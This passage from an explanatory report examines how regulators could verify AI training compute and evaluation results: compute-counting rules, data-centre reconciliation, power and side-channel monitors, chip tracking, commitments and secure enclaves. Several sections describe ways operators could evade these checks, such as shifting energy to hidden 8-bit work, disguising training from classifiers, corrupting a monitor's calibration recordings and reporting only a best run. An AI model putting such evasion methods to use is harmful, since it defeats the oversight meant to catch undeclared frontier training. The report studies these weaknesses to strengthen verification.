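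| Utilisation while training | Days needed for 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Days left over |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 76 | 2 |
| 43% | 67 | 11 |

Chip failures and fine-tuning could easily explain a discrepancy of two days. Erben and colleagues estimate that chip failures reduced utilisation by about 1% and that one stage of fine-tuning added about 1% to the compute. A discrepancy of eleven days would require a further explanation, such as longer interruptions or additional work included in the hours. The discrepancy does not affect the model's legal status, because even at 20% utilisation the chips would have performed 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the threshold for systemic risk.

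### DeepSeek-V3

The widely quoted training budget for DeepSeek-V3, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an exact total, but it can still mislead because it assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Adaptation to long texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
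| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Both columns add up exactly. The duration is also plausible, since the 2,048 chips that Erben and colleagues mention would have needed about 57 days. But the $5.576 million total excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, as well as the cost of training a separate model from which DeepSeek-V3 learned, so anyone who quotes it as the cost of developing the model from scratch is misusing a correct figure.

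Both exclusions could be acceptable in a notification to the Commission, which lets providers leave out exploratory research and the training of a model used as a teacher. Providers would still have to count the compute the teacher used to produce private training data.

The chip-hours alone do not show whether DeepSeek-V3 exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. If its H800 chips have the same 16-bit peak speed as the H100, they could have performed at most 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. With 8-bit numbers, the maximum doubles, so the model would exceed the threshold at just over 50% utilisation. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek's work as evidence that 8-bit training is promising, so a reader would need to know how much of the run used each format.

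### What should count

The preamble to the AI Act says that cumulative compute includes activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data (training data produced by a model) and fine-tuning. The Commission therefore counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, apart from a list of exceptions.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argued for counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and in the largest typical case they knew of, it took 14%. Developers may also fine-tune the same model many times, and measuring the total again each time would be impractical. They also noted that scaling laws, the known statistical relationships between compute and performance, concern pre-training.

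The first of these arguments has weakened. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, but developers now rely much more on synthetic data, training models to reason, and distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Heim co-wrote that later study, which counts all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters.

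Erben and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate a move and about 10¹¹ to train on it. Counting only the training step would leave out more than 99% of this compute. They would also count the compute used to generate moves, because the moves' value for training depended on the state of the model when it generated them.

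Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that developers could reuse for other models, partly because auditors can hardly tell which model produced a text. They acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble supports counting this compute. The Commission counts it unless the data are publicly accessible, and includes the compute for samples that the developer threw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

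Including the compute used to generate training data can add a lot to the total. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it. If the same model generates the samples and trains on them, and all samples are equally long, generating 100 samples takes 200 units of compute and training once on 10 of them takes 60, so most of the compute goes into generating the data.

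The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents several leading AI developers, sets out a narrower count. Like the Commission's count, it treats every operation equally whatever the number format and excludes operations that chips repeat only to save memory. It also excludes discarded versions of a model and allows approximations that change the total by less than 5%. If several variants of one model exceed a threshold, the brief would require a report only on the best variant every six months. It has no specific rule for synthetic data or distillation.

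The choice of rule can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold, as a hypothetical project shows. The developer first trains a large teacher model, then uses it to generate private training data for a smaller one. The figures are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is written as 10.

| Activity | Compute | Counted by Heim and Koessler | Counted by Erben and colleagues | Counted by the Commission |
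|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Generating private training data | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Failed experiments | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training the teacher | 20.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 33.2 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 10.2 |

Only the Commission's rule puts the smaller model above the threshold, and none of the three counts the largest item, the teacher's own training. Leaving it out is reasonable because if the teacher trained ten small models, counting its compute each time would put all ten above the threshold, however limited they were. But without it, a small model can acquire abilities that its official compute total does not reflect. The disagreement is partly about whether the total should measure the effort that went into a particular model or serve as a warning of what the model can do.

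Erben and colleagues warn that any fixed definition gives developers a reason to choose training methods that fall outside it. The Commission notes that its list of exceptions may change as the technology develops. Readers comparing totals from different years therefore have to check which rules the developers used.

### Checking a declared run

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require an estimate by each method and treat an implausibly large gap, such as a factor of more than ten, as evidence that a provider has broken the rules. A factor of ten is generous, because a developer could declare a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP as 9 × 10²⁴ by one method and stay within it, even if the other estimate were correct. Since the methods normally agree to within a factor of two, a regulator would have reason to question a much smaller gap.

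The Commission lets providers choose one method and did not adopt the proposal for two estimates. If it asked for two estimates, it would need a rule for combining them. Erben and colleagues propose the geometric mean in the body of their study but the harmonic mean in the annex. For estimates of 8.0 × 10²⁴ and 1.28 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.01 × 10²⁵, above the threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.8 × 10²⁴, below it.

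A regulator could also make its own rough estimate of chip-hours by dividing the energy used in training, which providers must document at least approximately, by the power consumption per chip. Erben and colleagues consider such comparisons highly feasible under the AI Act, because the Commission can request the necessary documents. They concede that comparing a provider's figures with one another cannot detect fraudulent reporting. A provider who understands the formulas can adjust the tokens, chip-hours and energy together.

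Records from a cloud company are harder for the developer to falsify. Cloud companies already keep data for billing and performance monitoring, which a regulator could use to estimate an upper limit on a customer's training compute. The actual figure may be lower, because the customer may have used the chips for other work. A developer could also split a run between several cloud companies, and the records offer less protection against falsification if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. Legal access is another obstacle. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

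Regulators could also check a developer's declared compute against the model's test results. Scaling laws link compute to performance, so a model that does unusually well for its declared compute deserves a closer look. Distillation complicates this check, because a small model trained on a stronger model's outputs can score well even if its developer reported the compute correctly. A high score could also come from better training methods or an understated total, and the regulator would need the training records to find out which.

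## Reconciling a data centre's total compute with its declared uses

A developer can describe one training run accurately and not mention another. Comparing the figures for the declared run, as in the previous section, won't detect the undeclared one, so a verifier has to look at the whole data centre. In compute reconciliation, the verifier establishes how much computing the data centre did in a given period, subtracts the amount used for the purposes its operator has declared, and examines the remainder.

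Baker and colleagues call this "compute accounting". They point out that *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) used the term differently, for an estimate of how much compute one customer consumed on a particular cluster. A cloud company can make that estimate without comparing the sum of all uses with the facility's total.

Comparing a data centre's total compute with its verified uses can rule out a large hidden training run. Such a run needs a minimum amount of chip time. If verified uses leave less than this minimum, no large hidden run took place there during the period. The verifier does not have to search for a hidden run or know how the operator would disguise it.

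The argument fails if the declared uses are false. An operator can train a model on chips it declared as serving users and still present an account that adds up to 100%. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator could pad a program with unnecessary instructions so that the task appears to need more computing than it does. The verifier therefore has to check the declared work itself, for instance by re-running parts of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes secure processors that would issue a receipt for each workload on a set of chips and could also confirm that a chip was idle.

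Baker and colleagues describe three ways to reconcile a facility's compute using sensors outside the chips.

| Method | What the verifier measures | What counts as explained |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Hours for which chips were active | The hours that an efficient operator would have needed for the declared operations |
| Power | Electricity use, converted into a number of operations | The declared operations, plus an allowance for operations that chips repeated |
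| Physical signatures | Hours for which chips were active | The hours in which power draw or data traffic looked like verified work |

All three have to deal with the fact that an outsider cannot easily tell how fast an active chip is computing. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the quality of the software.

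### Counting chip-hours

Chip-hours are the easiest quantity to measure. Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the unit that supplies power to each server, with tamper-evident packaging and cameras to protect them. The verifier then calculates how many of the hours the declared work explains:

explained chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

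Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and the verifier examines a 90-day period. The operator declares one training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the verifier assumes it ran at 45% utilisation.

| Item | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Total: 20,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours | 43.20 |
| Declared training run | 18.72 |
| Other verified work | 18.00 |
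| Unexplained | 6.48 |

The operator has explained 85% of the hours, but the remaining 15% would be enough for a hidden run of 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the same utilisation, just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The operator may have nothing to hide, however. If the declared run achieved only 35% utilisation, it took 24.07 million chip-hours, 5.35 million more than the verifier assumed. That inefficiency would account for most of the unexplained time, and the remaining 1.13 million chip-hours would be enough for a run of only about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

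### False alarms and missed runs

Two data centres could both submit the account above. In one, the declared run achieved 35% utilisation and 1.13 million chip-hours went to maintenance and idle time. In the other, the declared run achieved 45% and the operator used 6.48 million chip-hours for a secret run. The verifier's result depends on the utilisation it assumes.

| Assumed utilisation of the declared run | Chip-hours explained by that run (millions) | Unexplained (millions) | Largest hidden run that fits, at 45% utilisation |
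|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 24.07 | 1.13 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 40% | 21.07 | 4.13 | 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 45% | 18.72 | 6.48 | 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 50% | 16.85 | 8.35 | 1.34 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

If the verifier raises an alarm whenever a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would fit, it will raise one for both operators if it assumes 45% or 50%, but for neither at 35% or 40%. No assumed percentage can distinguish the two operators, because their chip-hours and declared operations are identical. The verifier needs another kind of evidence, such as the time it takes to rerun a sample of the declared run on its own chips.

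Baker and colleagues recommend assuming high utilisation, which makes false alarms more likely but missed runs less likely. If the verifier assumes 45% and the run achieves 50%, the operator can use 1.87 million chip-hours for other purposes while the account attributes them to the run. To avoid accusing too many honest operators, they suggest basing the assumption on what similar clusters have achieved in practice and helping less efficient operators to reach it. They acknowledge that this help would transfer technology to a possible rival, but expect the gains to be limited because training runs commonly reach about 50% already. An operator may also have a good reason for low utilisation, such as giving users faster answers.

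A fixed percentage would be a poor standard for how much an operator must explain. An operator with 20,000 chips has to explain about 86% of the hours before the remainder is too short for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 45% utilisation. With 200,000 chips, it has to explain 98.6%, and an error in the assumed utilisation would easily exceed the remaining 1.4%.

The verifier has to add up unexplained hours across periods, because an operator could pause a hidden run and continue it later. Two periods with 5 million unexplained hours each could together hold a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 45% utilisation, even though neither alone would be enough for 10²⁵ FLOP.

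### Necessary and repeated operations

Every operation uses energy, so a verifier could try to infer the number of operations from a facility's electricity use. That electricity also powers operations that chips repeat to save memory, so the verifier has to distinguish two kinds of utilisation. Model FLOP utilisation is the number of operations that the workload needs, divided by the number that the chips could have performed at peak speed. Hardware FLOP utilisation also counts the repeated operations.

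Suppose an operator declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they repeated some calculations. If the chips could have performed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed, model FLOP utilisation is 40% and hardware FLOP utilisation is 60%. This much repetition would be unusual. Repeating every forward pass once adds only a third to the declared total, so the chips would have to repeat each one 1.5 times on average to reach 1.5 × 10²⁵.

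A verifier who does not allow for repeated computation will find 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained in this run and suspect an honest operator. If the verifier instead allows 1.5 performed operations for every declared one, an operator who repeats nothing can hide an undeclared run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could cap the ratio. A complete ban on repeats would solve the problem, but it would make training much less efficient. The problem hardly arises when a facility only runs finished models, since this normally involves no repeats.

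Converting power into operations is also difficult because the energy per operation depends on the type of work. Baker and colleagues expect that the verifier may obtain only a list of possibilities, such as one number of operations if the server was training and another if it was answering users. They give an example of how an operator could exploit this. Measurements show that one server did either 100 units of task A or 200 of task B, while another did either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims to have done 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but it actually did 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. It can therefore produce results for everything it declared and hide another 100 units of each task. The verifier could counter this by rejecting wasteful assignments of tasks to servers.

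### How much compute a power meter can miss

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much an operator could hide from a verifier who knows a chip's total energy use and has confirmed the declared work. The total has three parts:

energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

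The verifier cannot separately measure the energy used by declared work, hidden work and overhead, so the operator can run the declared work with less energy and use the savings for hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues measured how much energy an operator could save this way on Nvidia's A100 chip. A 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers that the chip multiplied. The hidden operation that needed the least energy used 8-bit numbers and took about 0.51 picojoules. Each declared operation can therefore free up to 1.09 picojoules, enough for two hidden ones. Overhead, such as the power that an idle chip draws, also varied, which lets the operator hide more work.

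The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, the measurements limit hidden work to the smaller of

2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

The first expression is the energy limit and the second is the time limit. The 2 is there because the A100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. As declared work increases, the operator can save more energy but has less time to use it for hidden work. The two limits are equal at h = 0.42, where hidden work could reach 1.16 times the chip's full capacity for 16-bit operations.

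This is an upper limit, because it assumes the operator can achieve every saving at once. To test what an operator could do in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran an honest workload and a dishonest one that used the same total energy. The dishonest one completed the same declared operations plus hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true maximum for this chip is therefore probably between 0.41 and 1.16.

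Further knowledge about the work lowers the ceiling.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Ceiling on hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy as two language-model workloads tested in the study | 0.071 |
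| Also that the chip was never in its cold, unused state | 0.059 |

Re-running the work helps only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, which affects the energy per operation. Without it, the ceiling stays at about 1, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no way for a verifier to establish the clock speed today. They also relied on the chip's own energy counter, whereas a real verifier would need an external meter. They did not extend the formula to a facility with many chips.

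Applying the results to the 20,000-chip data centre therefore gives only a rough sense of scale. At peak speed, its chips could perform 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If the same shares applied, the demonstrated share of 0.41 would be 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the declared run. Even the lowest ceiling would allow 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Recognising work by its physical signature

The remaining method identifies what kind of work a chip was doing. Each training step ends with an update to the model's parameters. During the update, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so its power draw dips. These updates don't happen when a model is only answering users.

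Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. A classifier distinguished training, inference and work unrelated to AI with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways. For three of them, the classifier caught at least 99% of the disguised training, even when it had no examples of that disguise. The fourth used low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added parameters, and mixed the brief updates with ordinary inference. The classifier caught between 48% and 88% of this training, depending on the model, but at least 98% when they added a rule that looked for the dip in power. The four disguises also reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%.

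A chip's built-in sensors can provide similar information without new equipment. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98% accuracy with such data, although only 43% against the hardest disguise tested. But the operator's software reads the built-in sensors, so a dishonest operator could replace the readings with a recording of permitted work. An external sensor owned by the verifier avoids this problem.

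A classifier can identify training, but reconciliation requires the verifier to match activity to declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 GPU. Its monitor learned only from recordings of declared work (inference and idle time) and raised an alarm at anything that looked different. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden between stretches of inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

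If each of the 20,000 chips had its own monitor with that false-alarm rate, the verifier would receive about 4.9 million false alarms in 90 days, or more than 50,000 a day. The estimate of that rate is unreliable because it is based on one alarm in 8.8 hours, most of which were idle time. But the true rate would have to be thousands of times lower before inspectors could investigate each alarm.

A monitor can also fail by staying silent. Kimpson used one set of recordings to fit the monitor to declared work and another to set the alarm threshold. When only the second set included idle time, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 periods of training. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working well.

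An operator could cause a similar failure on purpose by training while the verifier makes the recordings used to set the monitor's threshold. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of these recordings reduced detection of one hidden run to zero. The monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so a verifier who tested it with ordinary training would not have found the fault. Kimpson concludes that verifiers should supervise the recordings and use test workloads that closely resemble declared work.

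The experiment also does not show whether the method would work at scale. Kimpson used one small model on one chip, and did not include the mixed updates that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for training in the simulated power draw of an entire data centre. Baker and colleagues add that an operator might compress declared work into fewer hours while keeping its signature, and use the time saved for something else. They call for pilot programmes and adversarial tests before states rely on such methods.

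### What nuclear inspectors do

Nuclear inspectors have long had to reconcile records with physical quantities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states are diverting material from civilian facilities to weapons. For each facility and period, it uses a balance equation:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory

Suppose a plant begins with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships 850 kg. It should have 250 kg left. If a physical inventory finds 242 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for, about the amount the IAEA considers enough for one nuclear explosive.

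The apparent loss of 8 kg may not be real. Scales and chemical analyses are imprecise, and some material sticks to pipes and equipment, so the measured difference is rarely zero even when nothing has been stolen. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 kg, an alarm set at 8.2 kg will sound in 5% of periods without a theft. It will detect a theft of 8.2 kg only half the time, and a theft must reach 16.4 kg to be detected 95% of the time.

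The same calculation applies to a data centre if errors in the estimated chip-hours are random. With a standard deviation of 2 million chip-hours, an alarm threshold of 3.3 million has a 5% false-alarm rate, and the chance of detecting a hidden run reaches 95% when the run uses 6.6 million chip-hours. At 45% utilisation, that is about 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Nuclear inspectors take their own measurements because an operator could falsify its records to show any material balance it wanted. They count containers, weigh some of them and send samples to laboratories, and they use seals and cameras to detect movements between visits. In a data centre, the closest equivalent is a meter that the verifier controls. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing two IAEA practices to protect the data centre's secrets. Inspectors would read the meters on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner could open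 a random sample of the meters to check for unauthorised functions.

The comparison with nuclear material accounting is limited because compute is not a physical substance that can be measured again later. When a result is unclear, the IAEA often repeats the physical inventory of plutonium, although this is slow and expensive. Nobody can remeasure last month's chip-hours, so a failed meter leaves a permanent gap in the record.

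The errors also differ because an operator can change the energy used per operation through the choice of number formats, clock speeds and data, but cannot change the weight of a kilogram of plutonium. Random errors shrink relative to the total as measurements accumulate, but an operator can bias every measurement in the same direction. The 5% and 95% in the data centre calculation would therefore not hold if the operator were deliberately deceptive.

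Missing chip-hours may have gone unused, but missing plutonium is dangerous in itself. A hidden training run also produces a file that someone can copy and send elsewhere, or remove entirely, without changing the number of chips in the data centre.

In both fields, an alarm is a reason to investigate. Kimpson compares an alarm from the signature monitor to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which may have an innocent explanation. Baker and colleagues describe a series of possible responses. The verifier could first ask for clarification, then inspect the suspicious part of the facility more closely and ask to see information that is normally confidential. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off its chips during the investigation.

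### Facilities missing from the register

Even a perfect reconciliation covers only the facilities that the verifier knows about. An operator could account for every chip-hour in its declared data centres and train a model somewhere else.

Chips are more like nuclear material than chip-hours are, because a verifier can count chips and return later to count them again. The verifier can use manufacturers' records to compare the number of chips made with the number registered.

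| Chips | Number |
|---|---|
| Made | 1,000,000 |
| Unsold stock | 40,000 |
| Reported as broken or scrapped | 60,000 |
| Registered in data centres | 880,000 |
| Missing | 20,000 |

Only 2% of the chips are missing, but they are enough to equip the 20,000-chip data centre from the earlier example. At 45% utilisation, they could perform 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

A gap in the total does not show where the missing chips are or whether anyone is using them. Some could have a new owner who never registered them, and others could be in a warehouse. A total without a gap can also be misleading. An owner could report working chips as scrapped, so inspectors would have to see the discarded chips. A manufacturer could omit part of its production from the records, especially if its own government wanted the chips for a secret project. The total also leaves out chips from manufacturers outside the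 agreement, and any sold before record-keeping began unless their owners declare them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, which makes the supply chain easier to monitor. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a violation may not need a single large building.

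This also makes it risky to exempt small facilities. With the same chips and utilisation as in the example, a site with 5,000 chips could perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The 20,000-chip data centre reaches a fifth of that level, so the order would not have required its owner to report it.

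Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators build a map of large clusters from public announcements, mandatory reports and chip sellers' records of large transactions. Satellite images and energy-use data could help find unreported clusters. EU regulators would need other governments' cooperation to get much of this information. Erben and colleagues consider unilateral surveillance intrusive and would reserve it for high-risk actors whom regulators suspect of persistent fraud.

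Once inspectors have found and counted the chips, they need to know if any leave. They could install cameras and return for further counts, which requires access to the building but no new technology. Servers around the world could also locate chips by exchanging signals with them, since a chip's response time limits how far it can be from each server. Each chip would identify itself with a secret cryptographic key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracted this key could make a chip appear to be somewhere else, so the method probably requires chips with better protection against tampering.

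## Tying a reported result to the run that produced it

Meters and chip counts show how much computing took place, but a verifier needs evidence about the run itself to check whether a particular test score or training run is genuine.

### Fixing the files in advance

A developer can make later changes to a file detectable by publishing a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the file, typically 64 characters long. A hash function computes this fingerprint from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The developer can therefore publish the fingerprint immediately and keep the file secret until later.

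For the test of 200 chemistry questions, the procedure could have four steps:

1. Before the run, the developer publishes fingerprints of the model, the questions with their answer key, and the evaluation software, which contains the rule for counting crashes.
2. After the run but before grading, it publishes a fingerprint of the log with the model's answers.
3. It grades the answers and reports the score.
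4. It gives the files to an auditor, who recalculates the fingerprints and the score.

To raise the score from 60% to 66% after grading, the developer would have to change 12 answers in the log, which would then no longer match its fingerprint. The developer also could not switch to a rule for crashes that gave a higher score.

Short files need an extra precaution. A score on 200 questions has only 201 possible values, so anyone could fingerprint all of them and see which one matches the published fingerprint. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number, called a salt, to the file before fingerprinting it, and reveals the salt later with the file.

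A commitment shows only that a file has not changed since its fingerprint was published. A developer can invent the answers, fingerprint the invented log and reveal it later, and the fingerprint will still match. It can also commit to many runs and reveal one. In the earlier example, the developer could publish fingerprints for all five runs and reveal only the log of the 68.0% run. A public register in which each entry names the model and the test would expose the four unrevealed runs, but not runs the developer made before registering anything.

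Secret questions make such rehearsals harder. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a benchmark called PeerBench, in which every model takes unseen questions in the same sealed environment. Its operators publish fingerprints of the questions and answers beforehand and later reveal a random subset for others to inspect. They therefore cannot change the answer key after seeing which models did well, but someone could still leak the questions to a developer.

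*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) proposes applying commitments to the grading in tests where language models judge other models' answers. Each judge scores an answer without knowing which model wrote it and puts a salted fingerprint of the score on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. The answering model reveals its name only after the fingerprint is recorded. The judge submits the score and the salt, and a program on the blockchain checks them against the fingerprint.

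Committing a judge's score before revealing the model's name prevents the judge from adjusting the score afterwards. The operator can still change the model, the questions or the answers, and could run a judge several times and commit only the score it prefers. The evidence that judges favour certain names is also weak. Pardasani and Singh had seven judges score three models' answers to 58 questions, with and without names. On subjective and factual questions, 3 of 36 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about two. They found larger effects in smaller groups of questions, such as those on politics.

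### Letting secure hardware run the test

An invented log gets past a commitment because the developer produces both the log and its fingerprint. In an attested evaluation, a chip signs the result of a test that it has run itself. The test runs in an enclave, a sealed part of the computer whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe the procedure:

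1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a test and the software for running it.
2. The enclave starts from a published program and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement containing the key and a fingerprint of the program.
3. The developer and the auditor check this statement. The developer then sends the model and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
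4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
5. The chip signs a statement that links the result to fingerprints of the model, the test and the software, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

The procedure keeps the model hidden from the auditor and the questions hidden from the developer. It also prevents some honest mistakes, such as reporting an earlier version's score as the released model's.

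Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and tested a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including the knowledge test MMLU, and compared the enclave with ordinary computers.

| Setup | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
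| No enclave, same number of processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, same price per hour | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, uncompressed model on a GPU | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues report in their introduction and conclusion that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but the prices in their table give a factor of 48. The lower figure compares an ordinary processor without an enclave ($2.61) with the GPU ($0.12). Adding the enclave multiplies the cost by a further 2.2. They expect an overhead of perhaps five times with GPUs that have their own enclaves. At the time, such an enclave could not span several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models.

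The chip signs whatever score the software calculates, even if the scoring rule is bad. It would have signed either the model's score of 51.4% or the 57.4% that results from excluding responses the software could not interpret. With 500 prompts, these percentages are consistent with 257 correct answers and 52 uninterpretable responses.

Everyone involved must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each reader can choose which signature to trust. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also makes the model and the test easier to steal, because an attacker would need to break only one of the enclaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by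 well-resourced states.

### Repeating the test

Without secure hardware, an auditor can run the test again and compare the scores. The scores will rarely match exactly, because language models usually generate text partly at random. The first three setups in the table used the same compressed model and test, yet their scores differ by up to four points. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the difference to random sampling.

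Suppose a developer reports 72% on 500 tasks and an auditor who repeats the test gets 68%. If the auditor treats the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.72 × 0.28/500 + 0.68 × 0.32/500) = 0.029

or 2.9 percentage points. The gap of 4 points is therefore only 1.4 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large about one time in six. For a 4-point gap to reach two standard errors, the test would need about 1,050 tasks.

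The auditor can learn more from the same 500 tasks by comparing the runs task by task. Many tasks are so easy or so hard for the model that it gets the same result both times. These tasks reveal nothing about a difference between the runs, and pairing the results removes them from the comparison. If b tasks succeed only in the first run and c only in the second, the standard error of the difference is

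√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where n is the number of tasks. The same scores of 72% and 68% can then be weak or strong evidence of a difference:

| Succeeded only in the first run | Succeeded only in the second run | Standard error, in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 95 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 90 | 70 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 10 | 1.3 | 3.2 |

The first row shows what an auditor would expect if success on a task in one run had no bearing on success in the other. In the last row, 460 tasks had the same result in both runs. If the runs differed only by chance, each of the other 40 would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time. Pardasani and Singh paired scores in their experiment by having each judge score the same stored answer with and without the model's name.

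To compare results task by task, an auditor who repeats an evaluation needs the developer's result for every task, which a headline score does not provide. A clear difference between the two sets of results does not prove that the developer lied. The auditor may have used a different prompt or version of the model, or the developer may have reported its best run, and a repeat will usually score lower.

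### Why exact repetition fails

Removing the deliberate randomness does not always make two runs identical. Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the sum rounds back to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

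An AI chip divides long sums among many processing units that work in parallel. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the result depends on the software routine, the way the chip groups requests, and the order of the additions. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks next when two are almost equally likely. That choice then influences every later word.

A verifier can reduce rounding differences between runs by using the same type of chip and software that always adds numbers in the same order, although this can slow the work down. The verifier can also accept small differences. Solberg cites TOPLOC, a method that fingerprints features of the model's internal values while tolerating rounding differences. A verifier who has the model can use the fingerprint to check whether the model plausibly produced a recorded answer.

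Any tolerance also leaves room for cheating. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) measured how much computation a company could omit by skipping parts of a long text that barely affect the answer. With perfect knowledge of which parts to skip, the company could omit 34% to 55% of the compute on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens while changing the output no more than ordinary rounding does. This fell to 19% to 37% when the verifier could see one more internal value.

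### Re-running parts of a training run

Rounding errors are a bigger obstacle in training, because each step starts from the result of the one before. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) found in tests on image classifiers that noise from the hardware and low-level software made it impossible to reproduce a whole training run, even with the same starting values, data order and settings. A verifier can still repeat segments short enough that the errors stay smaller than the differences between separately trained models.

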